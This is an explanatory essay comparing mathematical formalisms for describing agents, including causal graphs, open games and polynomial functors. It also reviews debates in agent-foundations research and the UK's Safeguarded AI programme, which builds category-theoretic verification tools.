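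This explains why coalgebras and polynomial functors looked different in the table. According to Libkind and Myers, researchers who used coalgebras mostly studied maps between systems, while others studied how systems compose and left out the maps. Earlier work that covered both usually required the systems to have identical interfaces, or assumed that inputs and outputs could be cleanly separated.

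The framework covers systems that plug together at ports, systems that share variables, and generalised Moore machines, including those for decision problems with hidden states. The modeller has to choose between them by first answering the six questions. None of the questions is about beliefs or goals, so a modeller can use the framework to tell when two thermostats are interchangeable, but not whether either is an agent.

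*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, a working paper by de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), is specifically about agents. It separates an agent's architecture from its implementation and divides the architecture into layers, including syntax and knowledge. The paper illustrates these two layers with a car assembly line. Syntax is the order of the stages. For example, the axle must go on before the wheels, whoever does the work. Knowledge is how to carry out each stage. For example, a worker might tighten the bolts one at a time, or a robot might tighten them all at once.

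In an agent's architecture, the syntax specifies how modules fit together, the knowledge layer specifies what kinds of knowledge the agent can hold and transform, and a third layer contains constraints, such as a requirement that actions be optimal. An agent is a functor that interprets the architecture in a "semantic universe", such as sets and functions, and satisfies the constraints. De los Riscos and colleagues work through architectures for reinforcement learning, causal reinforcement learning, schema-based learning and AIXI, and plan to add active inference.

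This should make comparisons easier, because two agents might share a syntax and differ in their knowledge, or the reverse. But the modeller still chooses the universe and the constraints, and much of the difference between the five languages lies in those choices. For example, an open game's rule of choice would be a constraint.

De los Riscos and colleagues use hypergraph categories as their syntax, as Lorenzin and Zanasi do for undirected graphs. In these categories we can bend any wire to turn an input into an output, and bending it back must return the original signal. Chance rules don't allow this, because a chance rule with no output can only discard its input. A translation into chance rules that preserved all the bending would have to reduce every variable to a single value. So chance rules can give a meaning to only some of the diagrams that the syntax allows, and anyone who models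 an agent with them has to specify which.

### Four systems in five languages

Verdicts on particular systems also differ between the languages. Kenton and colleagues gave the causal verdicts on the first three systems below. The last row uses the game in which each player gets 1 if both choose a and 2 if both choose b. Most of the other entries come from applying each language's definitions.

| System | Causal graphs | Factor graphs | Coalgebras | Polynomial functors | Open games |
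|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock that blocks a pipe | not an agent | has a Markov blanket, which settles nothing | trivially an agent | no verdict | no player |
| installed thermostat | not an agent, unless we include its designer | depends on whether it infers its setting | an agent, with at least two possible sets of beliefs and goals | no verdict | no player, but its designer is one |
| frozen trained policy | usually not an agent, but its training process is | usually a fixed factor | uniquely optimal for some goal if deterministic | no verdict | no player, but whatever trained it can be one |
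| one player who makes two choices | one agent | one joint model | one machine or two, depending on the interface | one interface or two | two optimisers in the original theory, one if we specify ownership |

The two verdicts on the rock are compatible because they answer different questions. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the rock would have been a different size if the pipe had been wider, and it wouldn't. McGregor and colleagues ask whether there is some goal for which behaving like a rock is optimal, and there is.

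The disagreement over the thermostat is mostly about the word "agent". A thermostat with crossed wires is still an agent by Biehl and Virgo's definition but not by Kenton and colleagues' test. Both sides expect the same behavior from it, so no experiment on it could show that either is wrong. The choice of definition still matters when we apply a theorem. Richens and Everitt's result about what agents must know assumes that agents adapt to changes in their environment, so it doesn't apply to everything that Biehl and Virgo would call an agent.

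Part of the disagreement about the frozen policy is factual. Suppose a thermostat has a fixed program that swaps its two settings whenever it has tried to heat a cold room and the room is still cold one step later. In a room where the heater never fails, it recovers from crossed wires after one wasted step, although nobody has changed its program. The policy has adapted, which is the kind of response that Kenton and colleagues look for, if "the policy" means the rule that currently connects temperature to setting, but it hasn't changed if the term means the whole program with its memory. People can disagree about which of these to call the policy, but they can test whether the device recovers.

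McGregor and colleagues' verdict depends instead on whether the policy chooses at random. A trained program that draws its actions from a probability distribution fails their condition of unique optimality, but it meets the condition if set to always take its most probable action. That is an odd thing for agency to depend on, and it suggests that unique optimality works better as a description of behaviour than as a test for agents.

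What happens with the player who has two choices can depend on whether something coordinates them, a fact that some of the languages can't express. Two people who choose separately can get stuck at (a, a), while one person who makes both choices will choose (b, b). A factor graph with a single distribution over both choices also favours (b, b), giving it a probability of about 0.85 if each pair of choices is weighted by the exponential of its total reward. The original open games always treat the choices as separate, while Kenton and colleagues' algorithm merges any decision-makers who share a utility variable, even if they can't coordinate. Open games with agency can represent both cases, but the modeller has to find out which one is true and include it in the model.

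## Whether disagreement over formalism has slowed or helped the research

Having several formal languages for agents could slow research if people keep proving the same results in different notation. It could also help if each group notices what the others take for granted. Duplicated results, results that no other group can use, and frameworks that their inventors abandon would suggest that it has slowed research. A new theorem that does without an assumption one group had exposed would suggest that it has helped.

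Signs that the research has stalled are common but hard to interpret. Cartesian frames duplicated Chu spaces, but Garrabrant used them to ask different questions. Garrabrant later became dissatisfied with frames, but that dissatisfaction led to factored sets.

The history of factored sets gives clearer evidence that disagreement over formalism slowed the research. Three years passed before a version appeared in the ordinary language of random variables. Some of that time went into new theorems, but in the meantime a statistician who wanted to use the idea had to learn an unfamiliar notation.

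There are also at least four cases in which someone exposed an assumption and then removed it:

| Assumption | Who objected | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| causal modellers start with the right variables | Garrabrant, from outside causal modelling | factored sets |
| good regulators are never needlessly complex | Virgo and colleagues, 55 years later | a theorem that covers all good regulators |
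| every decision belongs to a separate player | Capucci and colleagues, who work on open games | open games with agency |
| the modeller knows which nodes are decisions | Kenton and colleagues, who work on causal graphs | a test that finds decisions by experiment |

Garrabrant's objection to Pearl is a good example of a rival approach helping. But the last two objections came from people improving a theory they already used, so useful criticism doesn't always require a rival language. None of the four cases shows how fast the research would have gone if everyone had used one language, and most of the remaining evidence is testimony from participants.

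### A summit on finding the right abstractions

In May 2021, researchers in AI safety and applied category theory met online for an event called Finding the Right Abstractions. It grew out of conversations between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, and the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory. Spivak, Critch and Garrabrant organised it, with money from the Long Term Future Fund. It ran for three hours a day on six days over three weeks.

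Hirsh, a category theorist and the summit's official recorder, lists its aims in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* as bringing the two communities together around existential risk and human flourishing, helping each understand how the other thinks, and finding possible collaborations. The summit's premise was that AI safety depends on ideas, such as agency and control, that nobody had yet expressed well in mathematics, and that category theory might suit ideas that numbers don't capture.

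Speakers covered many of the approaches compared here. Garrabrant lectured on factored sets, Smithe on polynomial functors and statistical games, Libkind on machines that share resources, and Wentworth on abstraction as the information that stays relevant at a distance. Valeria de Paiva spoke about Chu spaces and Stuart Armstrong about Cartesian frames, which are two names for the same structure.

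David Jaz Myers, lecturing on disagreement between models, described three kinds of realism. Fixed realism holds that there is one model of the world and that whatever it describes is real. Covariant realism holds that there are many equivalent models and that only what stays the same in translation between them is real. Local realism holds that the models aren't equivalent and that the theory has to include a way of handling their disagreements. A field that adopted local realism wouldn't need to choose one formal language for describing agents, but it would need to explain how conclusions in different languages bear on one another.

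Hirsh noticed that in conversations between lectures, a safety researcher would raise a problem and someone, often a category theorist, would question the concepts in it instead of trying to solve it. For example, when a safety researcher wanted to control AI, a category theorist asked whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but could see why the safety researchers might find this frustrating. In most of the conversations Hirsh witnessed, the category theorists made no explicit attempt to move on from criticism to tools.

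The thermostat question was worth asking because it does have a useful answer. The thermostat's designer would respond to a change in the room's physics, but a change in the thermostat's rule wouldn't affect the physics. The following year, Kenton and colleagues, who were on neither side of that conversation, based their causal test for agents on this sort of asymmetry.

Hirsh thought the category theorists had an unstated strategy. When an assumption leads to paradox, mathematicians often drop it and add structure that does the same job. Early set theory let any condition define a set, which allowed a set of all sets that don't contain themselves. That set would contain itself exactly if it didn't. Mathematicians avoided the contradiction by specifying which ways of building sets are allowed. Hirsh saw Garrabrant's lecture as another example, because it no longer took Pearl's variables as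 given. Garrabrant came from the safety side, so the strategy wasn't limited to category theorists.

This is one observer's account, and it condenses real conversations. Some of the difficulties had nothing to do with mathematics. Hirsh often saw people unmute their microphones to speak, only for someone who had never muted to talk over them.

It is hard to show that the summit led to later collaborations. Hirsh suggested a second meeting, "Testing the Right Abstractions", where both groups would apply the ideas to see whether any worked. Three of the speakers, Myers, Spivak and Libkind, later appeared on one team in a British research programme, according to *Category Theorists in AI* (2025). The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, had recorded a conversation about AI safety and category theory that the organisers shared before the summit. These connections suggest the summit may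 have helped, but the community was small enough that the same people might have worked together anyway. The three speakers were also all category theorists, so their collaboration is little evidence that the summit brought the two fields together.

### Drifting apart and coming together

Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, has described a decade in AI safety as mostly divergence, with research partnerships starting from a sense of common purpose and slowly drifting apart. Demski thinks this happened because the field has no agreed way to measure progress, so researchers have to follow their own taste, and even two people with similar tastes will eventually disagree about something important.

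Demski felt this change in the spring of 2025, at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where a conversation with Garrabrant seemed more concrete than their earlier ones. It led to a paper that summer. While writing it, Demski found a use for factored sets, Cartesian frames and Critch's work on boundaries, which had seemed interesting but remote. Eisenstat's theory of condensation likewise gave Demski a use for Wentworth's work on abstraction.

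Demski and Eisenstat had both written papers that needed an algebra of random variables. Demski treated variables as partitions, as in factored sets, while Eisenstat used the standard definition and added arrows between variables. Demski came to think Eisenstat's choice was better and wanted to reformulate the ideas that way. The disagreement required some rewriting, but it also gave Demski two versions to compare.

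Demski acknowledged that others might not share this sense of convergence. An organiser of ILIAD, the conference for which both papers were written, replied that the event began from a suspicion that researchers had more in common than they assumed. This is some confirmation, though an organiser has an interest in the event's success. Another reader had noticed the same ideas recurring but couldn't say what linked them. Most of the work Demski mentioned also comes from people in or near the community around MIRI. The evidence would be stronger if researchers who use open games or active inference had reported the same convergence.

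### Can a theory of agents do without experiments?

In August 2025, Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) started an argument over whether researchers in agent foundations have enough contact with reality to tell good frameworks from bad ones. Altair was trying to explain why people in the field rarely run experiments. These researchers want to understand something in the real world, as scientists do, but their methods are almost entirely mathematical. Altair's own work consists of reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and Altair found it hard even to imagine a relevant experiment.

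Altair gave two reasons. The first was that powerful agents didn't yet exist and would be too dangerous to build just for an experiment. The second was that researchers already have plenty of information about agents and only need to understand it. Altair compared the field to the theory of computation, where someone who has the idea of a computing machine can work out a great deal about what such machines can do without building one.

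An anonymous critic of the original post replied that for every simplified model that captures something important, vast numbers of similar-looking models don't, and only testing them against reality can tell them apart. The critic argued that people remember the pure mathematics that later became useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. The critic also pointed out that researchers can already study humans and existing AI models, and saw little reason to trust a theory of agency about the first really powerful AI if it explains nothing about either.

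Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter is also very hard to study by experiment. Showell complained that agent foundations researchers reason about idealised superintelligent systems and make no testable predictions about real ones.

Altair replied that the critics had misread "experiments" to mean every kind of contact with reality. Altair reported constantly worrying about whether assumptions were realistic, and said the aim was to explain agency in general, including in current and near-future systems, and to reduce the risk from AI in practice. But after more than three years, Altair didn't yet have a theory that made claims strong enough to test, and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years.

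That answers the charge of indifference to reality, but much of the practical criticism still holds. A researcher who has no testable theory after several years can't use tests to choose between formalisms, and has to judge which assumptions are realistic.

One defender of the method, a commenter called aysja, listed scientific ideas that began with thought experiments or mathematics, including Turing machines, information theory and several of Galileo's concepts. The critic replied that many such ideas succeeded only after experiments had corrected or confirmed them. Both could be right, since an idea can begin without experiments and still need them later.

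Altair had said that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters replied that, as far as they knew, Turing's theory came first and addressed a question in pure mathematics. That makes his work a better example of theory preceding practice than of researchers deliberately developing mathematics for a practical purpose, which is what Altair hopes to do.

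Cole Wyeth expected language models to be reasonably good, without extra training, at predicting sequences from the universal distribution, which favours patterns that short computer programs can produce. AIXI uses the same distribution to make its predictions. The models apparently did well, and Wyeth offered this as a successful prediction. Wyeth called the connection very loose, and it concerns learning more than goals or choice, but the example shows that an idealised theory can suggest an experiment on a real system.

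Some of these languages have been tested, so the charge that the frameworks are never tested is also too strong. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared types of planning on thousands of small problems, and Richens and colleagues recovered world models from trained agents. But both studies used artificial environments, and they tested whether a method worked in a given language, not whether causal graphs or factor graphs describe agents better than the alternatives.

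Mateusz Bagiński found Altair's comparison with computation plausible but wasn't sure it was the right one, because agency might be more like the subjects of complex systems research, where surprising observations often come before the mathematics. For instance, biologists knew that metabolic rate rises with body mass in a regular way before theorists derived the pattern from how bodies distribute resources. If agency is like that, choosing a formalism first and looking for data later would be a mistake.

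### Is anyone really confused about agency?

People in agent foundations often say "we are confused about agency", usually to argue for more mathematics before anyone builds very powerful AI. Wyeth, who works in the field, questioned the phrase in *We are confused about agency*. People can use it to signal that they belong to the group, and it is unclear who "we" are. It also suggests that researchers lack even the basic concepts, although statistics, economics, game theory and other fields already have a large literature on agents, with many ideas in common. Wyeth put the probability that the phrase is simply wrong at about 65 per cent.

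Wyeth compared agency with life. Biologists have general principles, such as evolution, but living things work in many different ways, and no short theory covers them all. On this view, researchers should work on specific puzzles that matter for safety, such as what it would take for an AI system to reliably let another system correct it.

One commenter argued that the phrase means instead that the standard theory, in which agents maximise expected utility, has enough anomalies to suggest that a better one exists. Similarly, physicists before Einstein could have listed many successful equations involving space and time and still have been confused about both. Wyeth answered that maximising expected utility works well for ideal agents, and that there is no particular reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited time and memory.

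Another commenter, continuing the comparison with biology, said that a biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about gene regulatory networks, and couldn't have known what was missing. A third wanted the kind of understanding that lets a nuclear engineer calculate a power plant's output and predict how it might fail, which nobody has for agents in general.

One participant asked which of about twenty candidates, including a thermostat, a nematode worm, Amazon and AIXI, were agents. The person who replied had no strong view on whether the thermostat was a very weak agent or not an agent. They treated agents as a loose cluster of things that share properties such as learning and planning, and saw no need for a sharp definition.

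This disagreement affects how much the choice of formalism matters. If agency is like life, and no single theory covers it, it makes sense to use causal graphs to describe adaptation and open games to describe strategic choice. If a single better theory exists, the current formalisms look more like competing attempts at it, and researchers who choose badly may spend years on the wrong one.

Demski had named Wyeth as someone whose views moved closer to Demski's own in 2025. The later argument over this phrase suggests that any wider convergence doesn't yet extend to what kind of theory researchers are looking for.

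### Britain's bet on category theory

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed much more money to some of the same mathematics through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 and has a budget of £59 million. The original idea was to let a powerful AI design something, such as a controller for an electricity grid, and use mathematical models and proofs to check the design before anyone relied on it.

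In August 2025, 50 category theorists and software engineers working on the Safeguarded AI programme met in Bristol. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, suggested that they were using category theory because software based on general, abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. Baez, whose mathematics had influenced the work, had chosen not to join and watched with "profoundly mixed emotions". Matteo Capucci, who worked on both open games with agency and Safeguarded AI, described the programme as the next generation of control theory. Capucci thought much of the work was combining existing methods, and that the novelty was in doing it all at once.

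According to Baez's November 2025 Azimuth post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, many teams had been designing their own formalisms, and Myers had the large task of integrating them. The programme then cut all but a few teams from its main project, leaving those it cut free to do what they liked. The remaining work consisted of software for programming with category theory, example applications, and Libkind and Myers's double operadic theory of systems. Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others had until September 2026 to write a 300-page account of how it all worked.

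This looks like evidence that too many formalisms can slow a project, since the managers seem to have preferred one general framework to many specialised ones. But Baez was an outside observer who apologised in advance for any errors, and he didn't say that the difficulty of integration caused the change.

ARIA gave a different reason for changing course. In its interview that month, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said AI had advanced faster than expected. The programme had planned to pay a team to train AI systems to use its tools, but Dalrymple now expected ordinary AI models to learn many of those skills anyway. The programme therefore cancelled the training work and decided to make its tools more broadly useful.

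In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann notes that engineers already have many modelling languages, including differential equations, Petri nets and probabilistic graphical models, and that building in any one of them would limit what the tools could do. The programme therefore aims to build a "meta-ontology", a common base in which people can express and combine the other languages. Ammann is betting that "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" make this achievable. The most ambitious version would do for uncertain knowledge what the relational model of 1970 did for databases. The plan also moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools.

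ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and that Dalrymple became a technical adviser. The programme dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity, but said that the theory and tooling teams would keep their contracts and funding. If Baez was right that most of the theory teams had left the main project, they apparently kept their funding.

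By autumn 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed Myers's project as active, as well as Capucci's on specification languages and Filippo Bonchi's on coalgebraic metrics. It listed others as closed, including Zanasi's on string diagrams and Vanessa Kosoy's on learning theory and AI safety. A closed project may simply have finished. In early December, ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* page still showed the programme as open, and Ammann's plan has it running until the end of 2027.

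A July 2026 podcast listing, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), describes Dalrymple's shift away from the Safeguarded AI agenda because Dalrymple no longer thinks global coordination on safe uses of AI is plausible. Dalrymple still considers verified software and proof tools essential. The change was mostly about politics and the pace of AI, so it isn't good evidence that category theory had failed.

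The programme also tests agent foundations only indirectly. In an online discussion archived as *Category Theory* (2026), Baez said it was "not exactly about" AI alignment, and that its purpose was to let people tell an AI exactly what to do and check that it had done it. Someone can verify a firewall without deciding whether the AI that wrote it has beliefs or goals. If the common base works, it will show that many modelling languages can share one foundation, but it could still leave open which of them describes an agent.

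### Other reasons for slow progress

The field may be slow mainly because it is small. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a discussion among three researchers, one participant said that existing formalisms didn't seem very useful for understanding or avoiding the dangers of misaligned AI. But he or she thought that few person-hours had gone into finding better ones, so there was little evidence that the task was impossible. Another complained that young researchers in AI alignment waste much of their talent rediscovering what others already know. The three discussed sending junior researchers who know about alignment to work with senior academics in other fields, which might reduce this waste.

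Having few researchers and having many formalisms can each make the other a bigger problem. If ten researchers use five formalisms, only two people might be able to check any given proof. Five formalisms would be much less of a problem among a thousand researchers. This may be why one participant in the discussion called for more approaches to agency, to find out which details each one wrongly leaves out, and also for more places where people using different approaches could meet.

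MIRI's priorities have also changed, and Wyeth now describes it as focused on communication. Research can slow when an institute that supported much of a field's early work turns to something else, even if everyone agrees about notation. Wyeth mentions the change only in passing, so it is hard to say how much research was lost.

There is less evidence about funding. Safeguarded AI funds category theory connected with AI safety, but most of the money supports verification and software. We can't tell from this what the same amount would have done for theories of agency.

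The lack of experiments probably explains more about the disagreements themselves. Without tests that can rule out a framework, researchers choose by taste, which is how Demski explained the divergence. Altair's reason for not experimenting has become weaker since 2025. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that AI agents could produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. These may not be the superintelligent agents that worry Altair, but they are capable enough for a theory of agency to apply to them.

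The evidence for all these explanations is mostly posts, comments and recollections by people with a stake in the answer, several of whom appear repeatedly. Nobody in these debates counts duplicated theorems or compares groups that share a language with groups that don't. The testimony suggests that researchers have lost some time translating between formalisms, and that the differences have occasionally exposed a hidden assumption. There is little reason in it to think these differences are the main cause of slow progress. A shared notation would make other people's work easier to read, but researchers who disagree about what an agent is would still need a way to find out who is right.
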